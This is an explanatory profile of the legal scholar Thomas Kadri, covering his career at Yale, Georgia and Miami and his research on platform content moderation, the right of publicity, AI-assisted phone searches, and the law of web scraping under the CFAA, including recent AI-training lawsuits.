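# Thomas Kadri: career and research from Yale's Information Society Project to the law schools of Georgia and Miami

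## Legal training, clerkships and the Yale fellowship, 2010 to 2020

Thomas E. Kadri is a legal scholar who writes about digital privacy, speech and abuse. He is a professor of law at the University of Miami and a senior fellow at its Frost Institute for Data Science & Computing, according to the institute's *Data Ethics + Society*. He taught at the University of Georgia from 2020 before joining Miami in 2026.

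Four terms recur in his work. A platform is an online service, such as Facebook, that hosts what its users post and sets rules for them. Content moderation is how a platform decides which posts stay up, come down or reach fewer people. Scraping means collecting information from websites with automated software. Digital abuse is stalking, harassment, surveillance or invasion of privacy that someone commits or worsens with technology.

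### Studies and clerkships

Kadri grew up in England and France in a Lebanese-British family. He completed a degree in international relations at the University of St Andrews in Scotland in 2010, then spent 2010–11 at Emory University in Atlanta as a Bobby Jones Scholar, on an exchange that involves four students a year. Scholars may study whatever they like, and Kadri chose courses in political science, history and sociology that touched on the American legal system. He later told the University of Georgia that the year got him thinking about a law degree in the United States.

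Kadri earned his J.D. at the University of Michigan in 2015, graduating magna cum laude with the Henry M. Bates Award, the law school's highest honour for graduates. He was executive editor of the *Michigan Law Review* and, according to his 2021 CV, best oralist in the school's moot court competition. As a student, he had a placement with Judge William Alsup of the federal trial court in San Francisco in 2013 and spent a summer at the law firm Keker & Van Nest in 2014. In 2015 he argued an appeal before the Sixth Circuit as a student attorney with the federal public defender in northern Ohio. While still a student, he also helped the legal team in the Supreme Court case that recognised a constitutional right to same-sex marriage.

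Kadri then clerked for Judge Thomas Griesa of the federal trial court in Manhattan in 2015–16 and for Judge M. Margaret McKeown of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in 2016–17. A law clerk is a recent graduate who helps a judge with research and draft opinions, usually for a year.

### The Ph.D. in Law and the Information Society Project

Yale's Ph.D. in Law is a research doctorate for people who already hold a law degree and want to become law professors. Kadri finished his in 2020, with support from a Mellon fellowship. According to his 2025 CV, his dissertation was titled "Free Speech and Privacy in the Digital Age," and Jack Balkin and Robert Post co-chaired it. His publications from that time draw on both men's ideas. Balkin had coined the term "communications torts" for civil wrongs committed by speaking. Post had argued that free speech matters to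 democracy because taking part in public debate gives people a stake in the result, and not only because debate informs them.

Kadri was also a fellow of the Information Society Project (ISP), a Yale Law School centre for research on law, technology and society. Resident fellows do research in that field and may also run programmes. The WashingTech Podcast (2017) introduced Tiffany Li, then a resident fellow, as the head of a joint initiative between Wikimedia and the law school on online speech and access to information. In its call for 2026–27, the ISP encouraged projects on AI and the digital public sphere, suggesting subjects such as free speech, content moderation, privacy and antitrust. Kadri gave the opening remarks at an ISP event on surveillance and free expression in September 2018. In April 2019, he was the discussant at Yale's Freedom of Expression Scholars Conference for Lina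 Khan and David Pozen's sceptical paper on "information fiduciaries", the idea that technology companies owe their users duties of loyalty like those of a doctor or lawyer.

Kadri's CVs from 2020, 2021 and 2025 list the fellowship without dates, and his Justia directory profile leaves the date field for "Resident Fellow" blank. He probably held the post for much of 2019, because he signed a January 2019 draft of *Drawing Trump Naked* as an ISP resident fellow and an article published later that year as a resident fellow of Yale Law School.

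### Public figures in court and on Facebook

That later article draws on his dissertation and on that of his co-author, Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York. *Facebook v. Sullivan* (Kadri and Klonick, 2019) compares two systems that now handle complaints about harmful speech in the United States: tort suits, in which people sue over civil wrongs done to them, and content moderation at Facebook. The First Amendment, which protects free speech against the government, does not bind private companies. Yet Facebook had come to rely on two concepts that judges use to limit liability for speech, the "public figure" and "newsworthiness". Kadri and Klonick asked how that happened and whether the concepts still work.

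Kadri and Klonick used internal Facebook documents and interviews with current and former employees, dated between January 2016 and October 2018. They relied mainly on Dave Willner, who largely wrote the company's first internal moderation guidelines in 2009, and Jud Hoffman, who helped him turn ad hoc practice into formal rules. Klonick did much of the groundwork, and the joint article builds on *Facebook v. Sullivan* (2018), Klonick's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay opens with a brief summary of the Supreme Court cases, while the joint article spends about sixteen pages on the case law. The interviews are good evidence of why the rule-makers chose as they did, though some of that evidence is recollection from nine years after the events. The interviews can't show how often moderators got a case wrong, and Kadri and Klonick don't provide a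 count.

On the court side the story starts with *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The Supreme Court held that a public official who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court soon extended the rule to public figures outside government, then in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) refused to extend it to private people. Kadri and Klonick find three reasons behind the harsher treatment of public figures:

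- they can answer back through the media;
- they chose public life and so accepted the risk;
- the public has a legitimate interest in what they do.

Whether a person chose public attention matters a great deal in defamation law but hardly at all in privacy law. The *Gertz* Court thought that truly involuntary public figures must be "exceedingly rare" in defamation cases. Someone who sues over the disclosure of private facts, however, loses if the facts are of legitimate public concern, even if she was in the news because she was the victim of a crime.

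Facebook began distinguishing public figures from private people because of its policy on bullying. In 2009 campaigners were pressing the company to protect children, but the textbook definition of bullying involves a pattern of abuse by a stronger party against a weaker one, and a moderator looking at a single post can see neither the pattern nor the difference in power. So by default Facebook removed a post if the person it was about reported it as bullying, unless that person was a public figure. Hoffman's team made this exception because they did not want to make it impossible to criticise a president or a person in the news. Moderators searched for the person's name in Google News and treated anyone who appeared there as a public figure.

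Willner and Hoffman had deliberately refused any general exception for newsworthy posts that broke the rules, because they saw no way for moderators to apply one consistently. Executives later began to make exceptions. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, they overruled moderators who had taken down a photograph of a man with a shattered leg. In September 2016, Facebook removed "The Terror of War", the 1972 photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, from a Norwegian author's page. The editor of the newspaper *Aftenposten* protested on his front page, and Facebook backed down within hours. The following month it announced that it would allow more newsworthy material that broke its standards. By 2018 staff were deciding such cases one at a time, weighing "voice" against the risk of harm. The company had also changed its bullying rule slightly to give even celebrities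 some protection against calls for their death.

Kadri and Klonick's sharpest criticism is of the Google News test, which they think protects some people too much and others too little. A person with real power in a small community may never appear in the results, so she can get fair criticism of herself removed. Someone whom strangers have filmed and mocked will appear, and loses protection just when she needs it. Hoffman pointed out that the test can also be circular, because the news story that made a person "public" sometimes came from Facebook. In such cases, courts can consider whether the public's interest is legitimate or whether the person sought attention, but a name search doesn't test for either.

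They are less sure what should replace it, partly because they doubt that it is still fair to classify people by whether they chose publicity. "Alex from Target" was a teenager whom a stranger photographed bagging shopping in 2014. Within days he had hundreds of thousands of followers, and he soon received death threats. Justine Sacco did choose to post a joke about AIDS and race before a flight to Cape Town, but she could hardly have expected to be the top subject on Twitter worldwide when she landed eleven hours later. Willner had suggested thinking of such people as "sympathetic" public figures. Kadri and Klonick adopt the word but admit that it is opaque and hard to apply at scale. Foreseeability gives it some content, by asking whether a reasonable person would have expected the public reaction.

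In a reply to Klonick's essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Enrique Armijo thought defamation law already had the answer. In his view, people should become public figures only through some purposeful act of their own, and Alex went on a television talk show voluntarily. Armijo also pointed to the rule that a controversy must exist before the statement at issue. If Facebook applied that rule, a person whose only news coverage concerns the bullying would still count as private. Kadri and Klonick agree that this might be fairer than deferring to Google's algorithm, though they expect Facebook to complain about the workload. This approach would help Alex more than Sacco, who did act on purpose, and their doubts about choice are most convincing in cases like hers.

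Human judgement also causes problems. Facebook restored a Danish politician's picture of the Little Mermaid statue after she complained in public. It kept up Donald Trump's posts about barring Muslims from the United States but removed a similar post by the Israeli prime minister's son. It allowed the Boston photograph but not videos of Mexican cartel violence. Kadri and Klonick acknowledge that these are anecdotes, but they all suggest that Facebook favours well-connected users and American news.

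They argue that courts should keep the class of public figures in defamation law narrow, and that the Supreme Court should settle the status of involuntary public figures. They also want privacy law to start distinguishing people who sought attention from people who did not. They recommend that platforms add human review to any automated test of public-figure status and submit their decisions to independent oversight, because a company like Facebook makes the speech rules, enforces them and hears the appeals, while also choosing what to publish.

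### The right to portray real people

In *Drawing Trump Naked*, also from 2019, Kadri returned to the right of publicity, which he had first written about as a student in a 2014 piece for the *Michigan Law Review*. This state-law tort, which at least thirty-three states recognise in some form, forbids using a person's name or likeness without permission. Its core is commercial. A supermarket that puts its logo beside Michael Jordan's name without asking him, for example, may have to pay. The right becomes a problem when people use it against art. Before the 2016 election, the painter Illma Gore made an unflattering nude of Donald Trump, and his lawyers threatened to sue. Manuel Noriega, the former dictator of Panama, sued the makers of a video game for portraying him as a villain. The makers of the film *The Hurt Locker* won their case, but it took nearly six years. Kadri worries most that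 such cases lead other creators to leave real people out of their work.

Kadri sorts judges' answers to the problem into four defences. Some courts treat the First Amendment as a defence in its own right, some make the plaintiff prove actual malice, some apply state-law exceptions for news and matters of public interest, and some read the tort narrowly. All four protect speech on matters of public concern, but Kadri objects to the theory behind them, which he calls "educative" and traces to the philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn. On this view the Constitution protects speech because voters need information, so a work earns protection only so far as it informs them. In 1981 a federal judge in New York denied protection to a play whose actors imitated the Marx Brothers, because it was neither biographical nor an attempt to convey information about them. A higher court reversed the decision on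 other grounds. By the judge's standard, Gore's invented nude might not be protected, and Kadri thinks Trump might have won.

Kadri would start from the speaker's right to take part in public discourse. If the First Amendment protects that right, then painting a candidate is one way to exercise it, whether or not anyone learns a fact from the painting, and using a real person's likeness in public discourse should rarely lead to liability. This argument clearly draws on Post's work. Kadri says people keep a narrow interest in stopping the use of their image in some cases, such as deepfakes (AI-generated or AI-altered images, video or audio that falsely show a real person) and sexual images shared without consent. The difficult part of the theory is how a court should tell those cases from a protected portrait. Post and Jennifer Rothman later wrote in the *Yale Law Journal* that uses of a person's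 identity fall into public discourse, commercial speech and commodities, but said they had no mechanical formula for deciding cases.

### Facebook's appeals body and first courses

Kadri was writing for a general audience by then. In January 2018 he published "Speech v. Speakers" in *Slate*, about Twitter's new rules and the distinction between extremists and their speech. On 15 November that year, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would create an independent body to hear appeals over content. Two days later, Kadri and Klonick published an opinion piece in the *New York Times*, "How to Make Facebook's 'Supreme Court' Work", and on 19 November Kadri published "How Supreme a Court?" in *Slate*. Kadri and Klonick later cited the *Times* piece for the suggestion that Facebook should perhaps have its own binding constitution.

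In their 2019 article, Kadri and Klonick also wrote that users should get explanations, and that the body should apply ideas like newsworthiness consistently and be independent of the company's commercial interests. David Pozen, whom they cite, had called Facebook's existing model closer to "authoritarian constitutionalism" than to common law, because it had no independent tribunal issuing written decisions that bind later ones. The draft charter of January 2019 partly addressed this criticism, since the board would publish its reasons and Facebook would carry out its rulings. Before the board had decided any cases, Kadri and Klonick wrote hopefully of a meaningful check on the company's power, perhaps more hopefully than a draft charter could justify.

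Facebook spent the first half of 2019 consulting on the design of its oversight board, with more than 650 people from 88 countries attending the smaller roundtables alone. In May, Kadri presented a paper called "Structural Constitutionalism for Speech Platforms" at Stanford and Oxford. In June, he took part in the company's Berlin workshop on the board, though his CVs list him only as a participant and don't record what he argued. By then he was also presenting "Digital Gatekeepers", his article on scraping. "Networks of Empathy", on digital abuse, came out in 2020.

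As a student at Michigan, Kadri helped the law professor Mathias Reimann create and run a course on transnational law. He taught Current Issues in Internet Law at Yale in spring 2018. That summer he was an adjunct professor at New York Law School, where he taught cybercrime with the legal scholar Mary Anne Franks.

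## Posts, teaching and public roles at Georgia and Miami, 2020 to 2026

Kadri became an assistant professor at the University of Georgia School of Law in 2020 and an associate professor in 2025. In 2026 he moved to Miami as a professor of law and a senior fellow at the Frost Institute for Data Science & Computing. Georgia's law school still lists his old title in its online profile, but Georgia's Institute for Women's and Gender Studies lists the new one.

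According to the University of Georgia, Kadri moved to Athens in March 2020 to start his job there, but its journalism school, Grady College, dates his arrival to the autumn. Both may be right, since he spoke on a law school panel about Facebook that April and his first listed course began in the autumn. He had applied directly to the law school, which wanted someone to teach torts.

### Courses and free casebooks

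Kadri taught Torts most often, every autumn from 2020 to 2023 and again in spring 2025. He taught Cybercrime and a seminar on digital abuse in both spring 2021 and spring 2022. In his mid-2025 CV, he also listed Torts for autumn 2025 and Criminal Law for spring 2026.

American law students usually learn from casebooks, often expensive collections of edited court decisions with notes and questions. Kadri wrote three books for his own courses and publishes them free online. Georgia's provost supported this work with $15,000 in grants for affordable course materials between 2021 and 2023.

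Kadri has revised *Tort Law: Cases & Critique* the most, and it reached a fourth edition in 2025. In his first term teaching torts, he joined a workshop on torts and race at the University of Arkansas. He also wrote *Cybercrime Scenarios* (2024) with Samuel Won.

In *Dilemmas in Digital Abuse*, Kadri (2024) asks whether the law is adapting quickly enough to digital abuse, whether law is the right tool at all and, if so, which laws work best and who should enforce them. The dilemmas arise in civil rights, consumer protection, cybercrime, free speech, privacy and the rules that companies set for themselves. All of them involve gender, race, class and sexuality.

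Kadri had already brought that doubt about law into his teaching. In April 2022, while teaching the seminar, he moderated a conversation with Aya Gruber, a law professor whose book *The Feminist War on Crime* criticises feminists' reliance on criminal punishment. A month earlier, he had moderated a conversation with the lawyer Brittan Heller on regulating digital abuse.

Kadri has also written a book, dated 2025, on personal injury law in Georgia. His CV from that year lists *Georgia Tort Law* as forthcoming, and the law school's profile lists *Georgia Personal Injury*, which is probably the same book under a new title.

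From 2022 to 2024, Kadri was a Lilly Teaching Fellow at Georgia, in a development programme for junior faculty. In 2024, the university's career centre gave him an award for his influence on students' success.

### AI and police searches of phones

From 2021 to 2025, Kadri worked on "A Socio-Technical Framework for Handling Digital Evidence with Security and Privacy Assurances", a project supported by a $750,000 grant from the National Science Foundation. His colleagues on the project came from Georgia's School of Computing and Augusta University's School of Computer and Cyber Sciences.

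The project started from a problem in constitutional law. The Fourth Amendment requires a search warrant to specify the place police will search and the things they may seize. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant before they search the phone of someone they have arrested. But a warrant for a phone is hard to keep narrow, because an officer looking for messages about one drug sale can't tell which messages matter without opening others, and the same phone may hold years of information about the owner's health, relationships and family. If the officer finds evidence of a different crime, courts may let prosecutors use it under the "plain view" rule, which covers evidence that police notice during a lawful search. Judges disagree about how far that rule should extend to digital devices.

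Kadri and his colleagues wanted to know whether AI could narrow what police choose to look at while complying with the Constitution and privacy statutes. They spent most of the first year on what he called the "legal scaffolding", which covered how courts were treating phone searches and balancing privacy against the police's interest in evidence. The approach fits Kadri's broad idea of regulation, which includes social norms and the design of technology as well as legal rules. For example, a search tool would regulate officers through its design if it never showed them irrelevant messages.

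Two papers closely match the project's subject. One is a 2025 chapter in the collection *Digital Forensics and Cyber Crime*, which Kadri wrote with Khan Mohammad Al Farabi, Gagan Agrawal, Gokila Dorai, Rajon Bardhan and Hoda Maleki. It evaluates and extends techniques for predicting the specific topic of a piece of text in forensic data. In a phone search, software that sorts messages by topic could in principle let an investigator with a warrant for drug offences see only the messages about drugs.

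That protection would depend on the tool's errors. A tool that labels too few messages as relevant will hide evidence, including evidence that might clear the suspect, while one that labels too many will allow the general search that the warrant was supposed to prevent. Someone also has to choose the topics and decide how likely a message must be to be relevant before the software shows it. Whoever makes those choices would take over some of the officer's discretion, so it would matter a good deal whether that was a judge, a police department or a software supplier.

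The other paper, with Rahman and colleagues, was under review in mid-2025. It is a preliminary study that uses what its title calls "hybrid AI" to analyse past search warrants, the documents that allow a search before anyone opens a phone. Georgia's descriptions of the project also broadened. An early account was about limiting police discretion, while the law school later wrote of AI's potential to "reveal and constrain" how both police and judges obtain people's data. Revealing is probably easier than constraining, because a study of old warrants can show a pattern without anyone having to trust the software in a live investigation.

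Kadri lists himself as co-principal investigator on the grant, meaning one of several researchers who share responsibility for it, while both universities call him the principal investigator. His own description is probably more reliable, because it is more modest and names the partner departments. The University of Georgia described the grant as lasting three years, but his CV lists it as running until 2025, which suggests that the work took longer than planned.

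### Affiliations, visiting posts and the Cornell clinic

At Georgia, Kadri also held a courtesy appointment, or secondary title, at the journalism school. He was an affiliate of the women's studies institute from 2020 and of the Institute for Cybersecurity and Privacy from 2021. He has remained affiliated with the women's studies institute since moving to Miami.

In 2020 Kadri was a visiting scholar at Insper, a university in São Paulo, where he presented his work on scraping that February and spoke on a panel about disinformation and elections. He returned in May 2022 to give a keynote on the law and technology of digital evidence and a talk on abuse in the metaverse. In 2025 he was a visiting fellow in the law department of the European University Institute in Florence. According to the Dean Rusk International Law Center's *Georgia Law Professor Thomas Kadri selected as Visiting Fellow*,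 awards worth $13,500 paid for the stay, during which he planned to study European approaches to regulating deepfakes.

His longest-running role outside his own universities is at Cornell's Clinic to End Tech Abuse. He began there in 2020 as an affiliated researcher and volunteer, and became its legislative and policy director in 2022. In that job he advises lawmakers and technology companies on protecting survivors of abuse, comments on draft federal and state bills, and has testified before legislative committees. Also in 2022, he joined the board of Project Safe, a nonprofit that works against domestic violence in Georgia. He had spoken to the board about digital abuse that February, and spoke to it again in March 2024 about stalkers' use of internet-connected cars.

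Kadri has served since 2020 on the executive committee of the torts section of the Association of American Law Schools, and has chaired it. At Georgia he sat on the law school's hiring committee from 2021 to 2024 and chaired a planning committee on faculty diversity. He advised two student societies, one for Middle Eastern law students and one for students interested in privacy, security and technology. He has reviewed manuscripts for law journals at Harvard, Yale, Stanford and Chicago. Kadri gave the opening remarks when Judge McKeown, for whom he had clerked, lectured at Georgia in March 2024.

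### Paid advice to Meta

Since 2020 Kadri has also belonged to the "Expert Circle", a group of outside researchers who advise Meta on online abuse. Members receive honoraria of $6,000 to attend roundtable discussions, and nondisclosure agreements cover any confidential information they hear. Kadri discloses this in his CV. He gave the first payment to charity but kept later ones because he concluded that a for-profit company should pay outside experts for their time and labour. He says the money is unconnected to academic research.

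The reason he gives is fair, since Meta would otherwise get expert advice for nothing and can easily afford the fee. But he was already in the group when his articles on scraping and on platforms' power came out in 2021 and 2022, and those articles concern companies like Meta. An honorarium can create a conflict of interest even if it doesn't pay for a particular article, because a scholar may also value the access and want the invitations to continue. The disclosure lets readers take that into account, although it doesn't give the number of payments or the subjects of the discussions. Kadri may also know things about Meta's handling of abuse that the nondisclosure agreements prevent him from using in his published work.

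### The move to Miami

Miami hired Kadri to teach Criminal Law and Torts while he researches how law responds to digital harms, according to the University of Miami School of Law's *Technology Law* news page. IDSC also lists Cybercrime and a seminar on digital harms among his subjects, so he still teaches most of what he taught at Georgia. When he arrived, he had recently won the 2025 Women, Gender & the Law Emerging Scholar Award.

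His fellowship at the institute is in the Data Ethics and Society programme. Andres Sawicki, a Miami professor of intellectual property law, directs the programme, which the institute runs with the university's ethics programmes and its bioethics institute. Their earlier collaborations covered what intelligent machines should be used for and who should use them, as well as the privacy problems caused when organisations collect data, watch people or reuse information for a new purpose. They also added data ethics to the university's training in responsible research.

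The University of Miami School of Law has also presented Kadri as an AI scholar. Its *Miami Law faculty at the forefront of AI governance* (2026) announced an IDSC magazine feature on three professors working on AI regulation: Kadri, Sawicki and Yonathan Arbel, a specialist in private law and legal technology who also joined the faculty that year. Five days later, the school's *Professor Thomas Kadri explores privacy, technology, and public safety* (2026) described his interests more broadly, covering data privacy, online platforms and emerging technologies, and mentioned his outreach to practitioners.

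The wider description suits him better. Kadri spoke on panels about algorithmic justice and the digitalisation of courts in 2022, and took part in a Boston University workshop on AI accountability in June 2025. But his AI research has mostly dealt with police searches and deepfakes rather than with how governments should oversee AI developers in general.

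## Web scraping and the power of platforms

Much of Kadri's work on platforms concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed with hackers in mind. The act forbids people to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding the permission they have. Violating it is a crime, and the computer's owner can also sue if the loss is large enough. All fifty states have similar statutes, which together with the CFAA make up cyber-trespass law.

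In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Kadri (2021) starts the CFAA's history at Camp David in 1983, where Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who nearly starts a world war by breaking into a Pentagon computer. Reagan later asked his generals whether it could happen. The law that followed protected only financial records on a narrow set of computers. Congress then removed those limits, and the CFAA now reaches every website. A person can violate it without having a bad motive or doing any harm.

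Congress never defined "without authorization", so judges borrowed from the law of trespass to land. A landowner can order a visitor to leave, put up a "No Entry" sign or build a fence. Courts accepted online equivalents, so a platform could withdraw permission by sending a cease-and-desist letter, listing rules in its terms of service or blocking a visitor's software. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, said in *EF Cultural Travel v. Zefer* that an explicit ban on scrapers posted on the website would be enough. Other courts decided that breaking a site's terms was not a crime by itself, but a platform could usually avoid this limit by sending a letter. Platforms could therefore use the law to bar anyone they chose from pages that were otherwise open to the public.

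### Websites as private land

Kadri thinks courts have given websites more protection than land. Roughly speaking, a landowner who lets in more of the public finds it harder to keep particular people out. But courts have often let an online platform exclude anyone for any reason once it has given notice. Kadri calls this the "blackacre principle", after law teachers' name for an imaginary plot of land.

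He objects that this power lets platforms make public policy in their own interest, and his first examples concern competition. Southwest Airlines used the CFAA against a travel company that collected its fares and flight times. LinkedIn tried to stop hiQ, a start-up that analysed public profiles to predict which employees other companies might recruit, while developing similar services itself. Car rental companies blocked Autoslash, which tracked their prices and reportedly saved its customers about 25%. Kadri also cites a study from Israel, where grocery prices fell by around 5% after a law made shops share their prices in digital form. The study is good evidence for open prices, though the shops were required to disclose them and scraping was not involved.

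Platforms can also stop other companies from building services on top of theirs. Power Ventures let people use several social networks through one page, and its users gave it permission to access their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop, sued when it didn't, and won. Kadri worries that the same could happen to Gobo, an experimental tool from the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman that lets people set their own rules for what appears in their feeds.

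The research examples in *Digital Gatekeepers* are more persuasive, because platforms have an obvious reason to avoid hostile studies. Academics who examined Airbnb found that hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. Two journalists showed that Amazon put its own products ahead of cheaper deals. Both projects relied on scraping and went ahead despite the law, so they illustrate what scraping can reveal but can't establish how much research the CFAA has prevented.

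Kadri objects that platforms don't have to follow the privacy rules they enforce against others. LinkedIn told the court that hiQ threatened its members' privacy while LinkedIn itself sold recruiters access to the same information. Facebook asked some users for their email passwords to verify their accounts, then collected the contacts of about 1.5 million people. The CFAA did not protect those people, because Facebook can always authorise itself to use its own servers.

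Other scholars have continued this criticism. In *The Platform Property Paradox*, Guggenberger (2026) argues that legal rights to exclude let companies like Amazon and Google capture the growing returns from their networks, and that this mainly benefits companies already in the lead.

Kadri's remedy has three steps, all for Congress:

- It should say that the CFAA doesn't apply to websites open to the general public, including those where anyone can get in by creating an account.
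- It should make large platforms interoperable, meaning that other services can connect to them, and protect services that connect without the platform's permission.
- It should regulate how companies collect and use public information, and apply the same rules to the platforms.

Platforms could still use technical measures to slow scrapers, but they couldn't turn to a court or a prosecutor when those measures failed. For the second step, Kadri builds on the ACCESS Act, a bill covering platforms with at least 100 million monthly users. The bill would let people appoint an outside company, registered with the Federal Trade Commission, to manage their accounts across several platforms.

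He says the steps work only together. Clearview AI is an example of the risk in separating them. The company scraped more than 3 billion photographs from sites like Facebook and YouTube to build facial-recognition software, which it sold to police departments. If Congress took the first step without the third, it would remove one of the few legal obstacles to another company doing the same. This makes the package vulnerable, because courts can narrow the CFAA by themselves but can't write a privacy law.

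Kadri also doubted that platforms would respond by hiding more pages, because they would lose users and advertising money. He may have been too optimistic, since in mid-2023 Twitter temporarily stopped people from reading posts without logging in. Elon Musk, its owner, blamed scraping by AI companies.

### Chander's reply

Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, mostly agrees with Kadri. In *Storming Zuckerberg's Castle*, he rejects an idea he associates with the legal scholar Richard Epstein, that a company's server is its castle. A server receives far more ordinary visitors than a castle does, and its owner could never negotiate terms with all of them. But Chander thinks it is hard to say exactly where a platform's control should end.

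Chander's account of Power Ventures is less favorable. The company offered $100 to users who signed up 100 friends, and it used their Facebook accounts to send the invitations. Chander expects many similar promotions in a market with many competing networks, and people will disagree about which ones a platform may block. Kadri's test of public access doesn't help much, because Power Ventures was using private accounts with their owners' permission. Kadri's second step would have to settle the matter. The ACCESS Act would let a platform shut out an outside company only for repeated fraud or malicious activity, and it is debatable whether unwanted invitations count as malicious.

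Chander bases his main warning on the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In 2014 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan offered a Facebook app that about 250,000 to 270,000 people used. The app collected information about them and their friends, which Kogan passed to a company linked to Cambridge Analytica. Facebook later paid $5 billion to settle with the Federal Trade Commission.

This example supports both men's arguments. Kogan broke Facebook's terms, but Facebook did little to enforce them, which supports Kadri's view that platforms do a poor job of protecting privacy. It also shows a problem with interoperability. When a person gives a new service access to her account, she may hand over information about friends who never agreed, and registering the service with a regulator doesn't give those friends a choice. Kadri's third step would have to protect them, but he doesn't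 explain how in his proposal.

Chander adds that a platform's records usually cover people in many countries, so a transfer that American law requires might break European law. An American law that protects the platform from lawsuits wouldn't protect it abroad. This is a serious objection to compulsory sharing, but it matters less for ordinary scraping, where the platform isn't handing anything over.

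### What *Van Buren* changed

*Digital Gatekeepers* went to print at the end of April 2021, five weeks before the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant in Georgia had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The Court held that he hadn't broken the CFAA because he had permission to use the database, though not for that purpose. Liability depended on whether he was allowed to access the information, which the Court described as whether the gates were "up or down", regardless of his reasons.

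The ruling made much of what Kadri had written about terms of service out of date. A person who may view a page doesn't commit a federal crime merely by using it for a purpose the site forbids. His first step also became less urgent. But in a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers can restrict access under the statute or whether contracts and policies can too. Kadri had predicted that the case probably wouldn't clear up all the confusion, and it didn't. The ruling didn't affect his second and third steps, because *Van Buren* didn't concern interoperability or privacy law.

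The Supreme Court then told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, which it had decided in hiQ's favour in 2019. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result. It reasoned that public web pages have no access restrictions, so the words "without authorization" probably don't apply to them. But the judges were reviewing a temporary order and needed to find only that hiQ had raised serious questions.

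LinkedIn eventually used contract law to get the control that it couldn't get under the CFAA. Later that year, a trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ settled by accepting a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

### What the First Amendment adds

For *Platforms as Blackacres* (2022), Kadri interviewed a journalist who scrapes websites to expose harmful technology. The man insisted on anonymity because his lawyer feared that he would be confessing to a crime. Kadri argues in the paper that the Constitution should protect people like him.

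The First Amendment can apply when a court or a prosecutor punishes a scraper under a statute, though it doesn't stop Facebook from blocking the scraper with its own software. Kadri argues that cyber-trespass law violates the First Amendment by giving platforms unlimited discretion to keep people from information that is already public. Researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination had already brought a related case, *Sandvig*, in federal court in Washington. The judge accepted that recording public websites for research arguably involves a First Amendment interest, but largely avoided the constitutional question by reading the CFAA narrowly.

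*Van Buren* interprets a single federal statute. A constitutional rule would also limit state laws, and Congress couldn't reverse it. Kadri would give cyber-trespass law no force on websites open to the general public and strong force on those that aren't. To tell them apart, he would look at how people communicate on a site, which he calls its "social structure", as well as whether it has a password.

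That test makes sense of some difficult cases. A news site that gives an account to anyone who asks is effectively public, while a small support group may be private even if its moderators rarely turn people away. But the test is also vague, which is a serious fault in a criminal law. A scraper can't predict how a judge will view a site's social structure as easily as she can see a password page.

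Critics have a better argument based on privacy. If people have a constitutional right to gather public information, companies like Clearview can use that right to attack the privacy laws that Kadri wanted in 2021. Clearview tried this defence when the American Civil Liberties Union sued it under Illinois's biometric data law, but a state judge rejected it in 2021. Kadri's objection to discretion suggests an answer, because a law against scanning faces without consent targets a particular harm and applies to everyone, while cyber-trespass law lets a platform choose whom to punish. This answer works well for face scans, but it would be harder to use to defend a law against collecting names and job titles.

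### A journalist who ignores a warning

Suppose a journalist writes a program to collect 10,000 public profiles from a networking site because she wants to know whether its search results favour men. The platform sends her a letter telling her to stop, but she carries on.

Under the broad reading of the CFAA, the letter ended her permission, so each later visit was unauthorised. She could be prosecuted for obtaining information on those visits, and her good motive would be no defence. The platform could also sue if it proved at least $5,000 in losses over a year, which can include the cost of investigating what she did.

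After *Van Buren* and *hiQ*, her position depends on where she is and how she works. In the western states covered by the Ninth Circuit, she has a strong defence to a CFAA claim if she never logs in. Elsewhere, *Van Buren* helps her, but the platform can still argue that its cease-and-desist letter revoked her authorisation. Federal prosecutors' charging policy, revised in May 2022, also treats a clear letter of this kind as withdrawing authorisation. If she has an account, the platform can say that she agreed to its terms and sue her for breach of contract, as LinkedIn did with hiQ. If she needs the account to see the profiles, her case looks more like that of Power Ventures.

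Under Kadri's approach, the letter would not affect her liability under cyber-trespass law. She would be safe under the CFAA even if she had to log in, provided that practically anyone could open an account, and the First Amendment would give her a defence under state law. The platform could still try to block her program. She could also still face a contract claim, because neither narrowing the CFAA nor limiting cyber-trespass law automatically removes it. Any new privacy law would govern what she did with the profiles. She could probably publish her findings without trouble, but a searchable copy of all 10,000 profiles would be much harder to defend.

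### Scraping and AI companies

Platforms have increasingly relied on other laws since *hiQ*, with mixed results. Meta lost to the scraping company Bright Data in January 2024 because a judge found that its terms didn't forbid collecting public data while logged out. A few months later, Judge William Alsup, with whom Kadri had a student placement, dismissed X's complaint against the same company. Alsup thought X was trying to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users, which is a matter for federal copyright law. The CFAA can still apply to data behind a login, but website owners have to prove their losses. In January 2025, a federal judge in Delaware overturned a jury's verdict for Ryanair against Booking.com because the airline hadn't shown the required $5,000 in losses.

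Lawsuits over AI training have made it more important which law a plaintiff sues under. Authors and publishers mostly sue for copyright infringement, so their cases are about copying the work rather than access to a website. A platform usually doesn't own what its users write, so it needs a different claim. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for scraping posts to train Anthropic's models. It relied on state law, including breach of contract and trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, such as a server. California's highest court has limited the trespass claim to cases where the intruder damages a computer system or impairs how it works.

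In October 2025, Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and several scraping firms under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to break technical locks on copyrighted works. Kadri had identified that statute in 2021 as another law that platforms could use against rivals. In November 2025, Amazon brought a CFAA claim against Perplexity over an AI agent that shopped through customers' accounts with their permission. The case raises almost the same question as *Power Ventures*, and Kadri's second step was meant to settle disputes of this kind.

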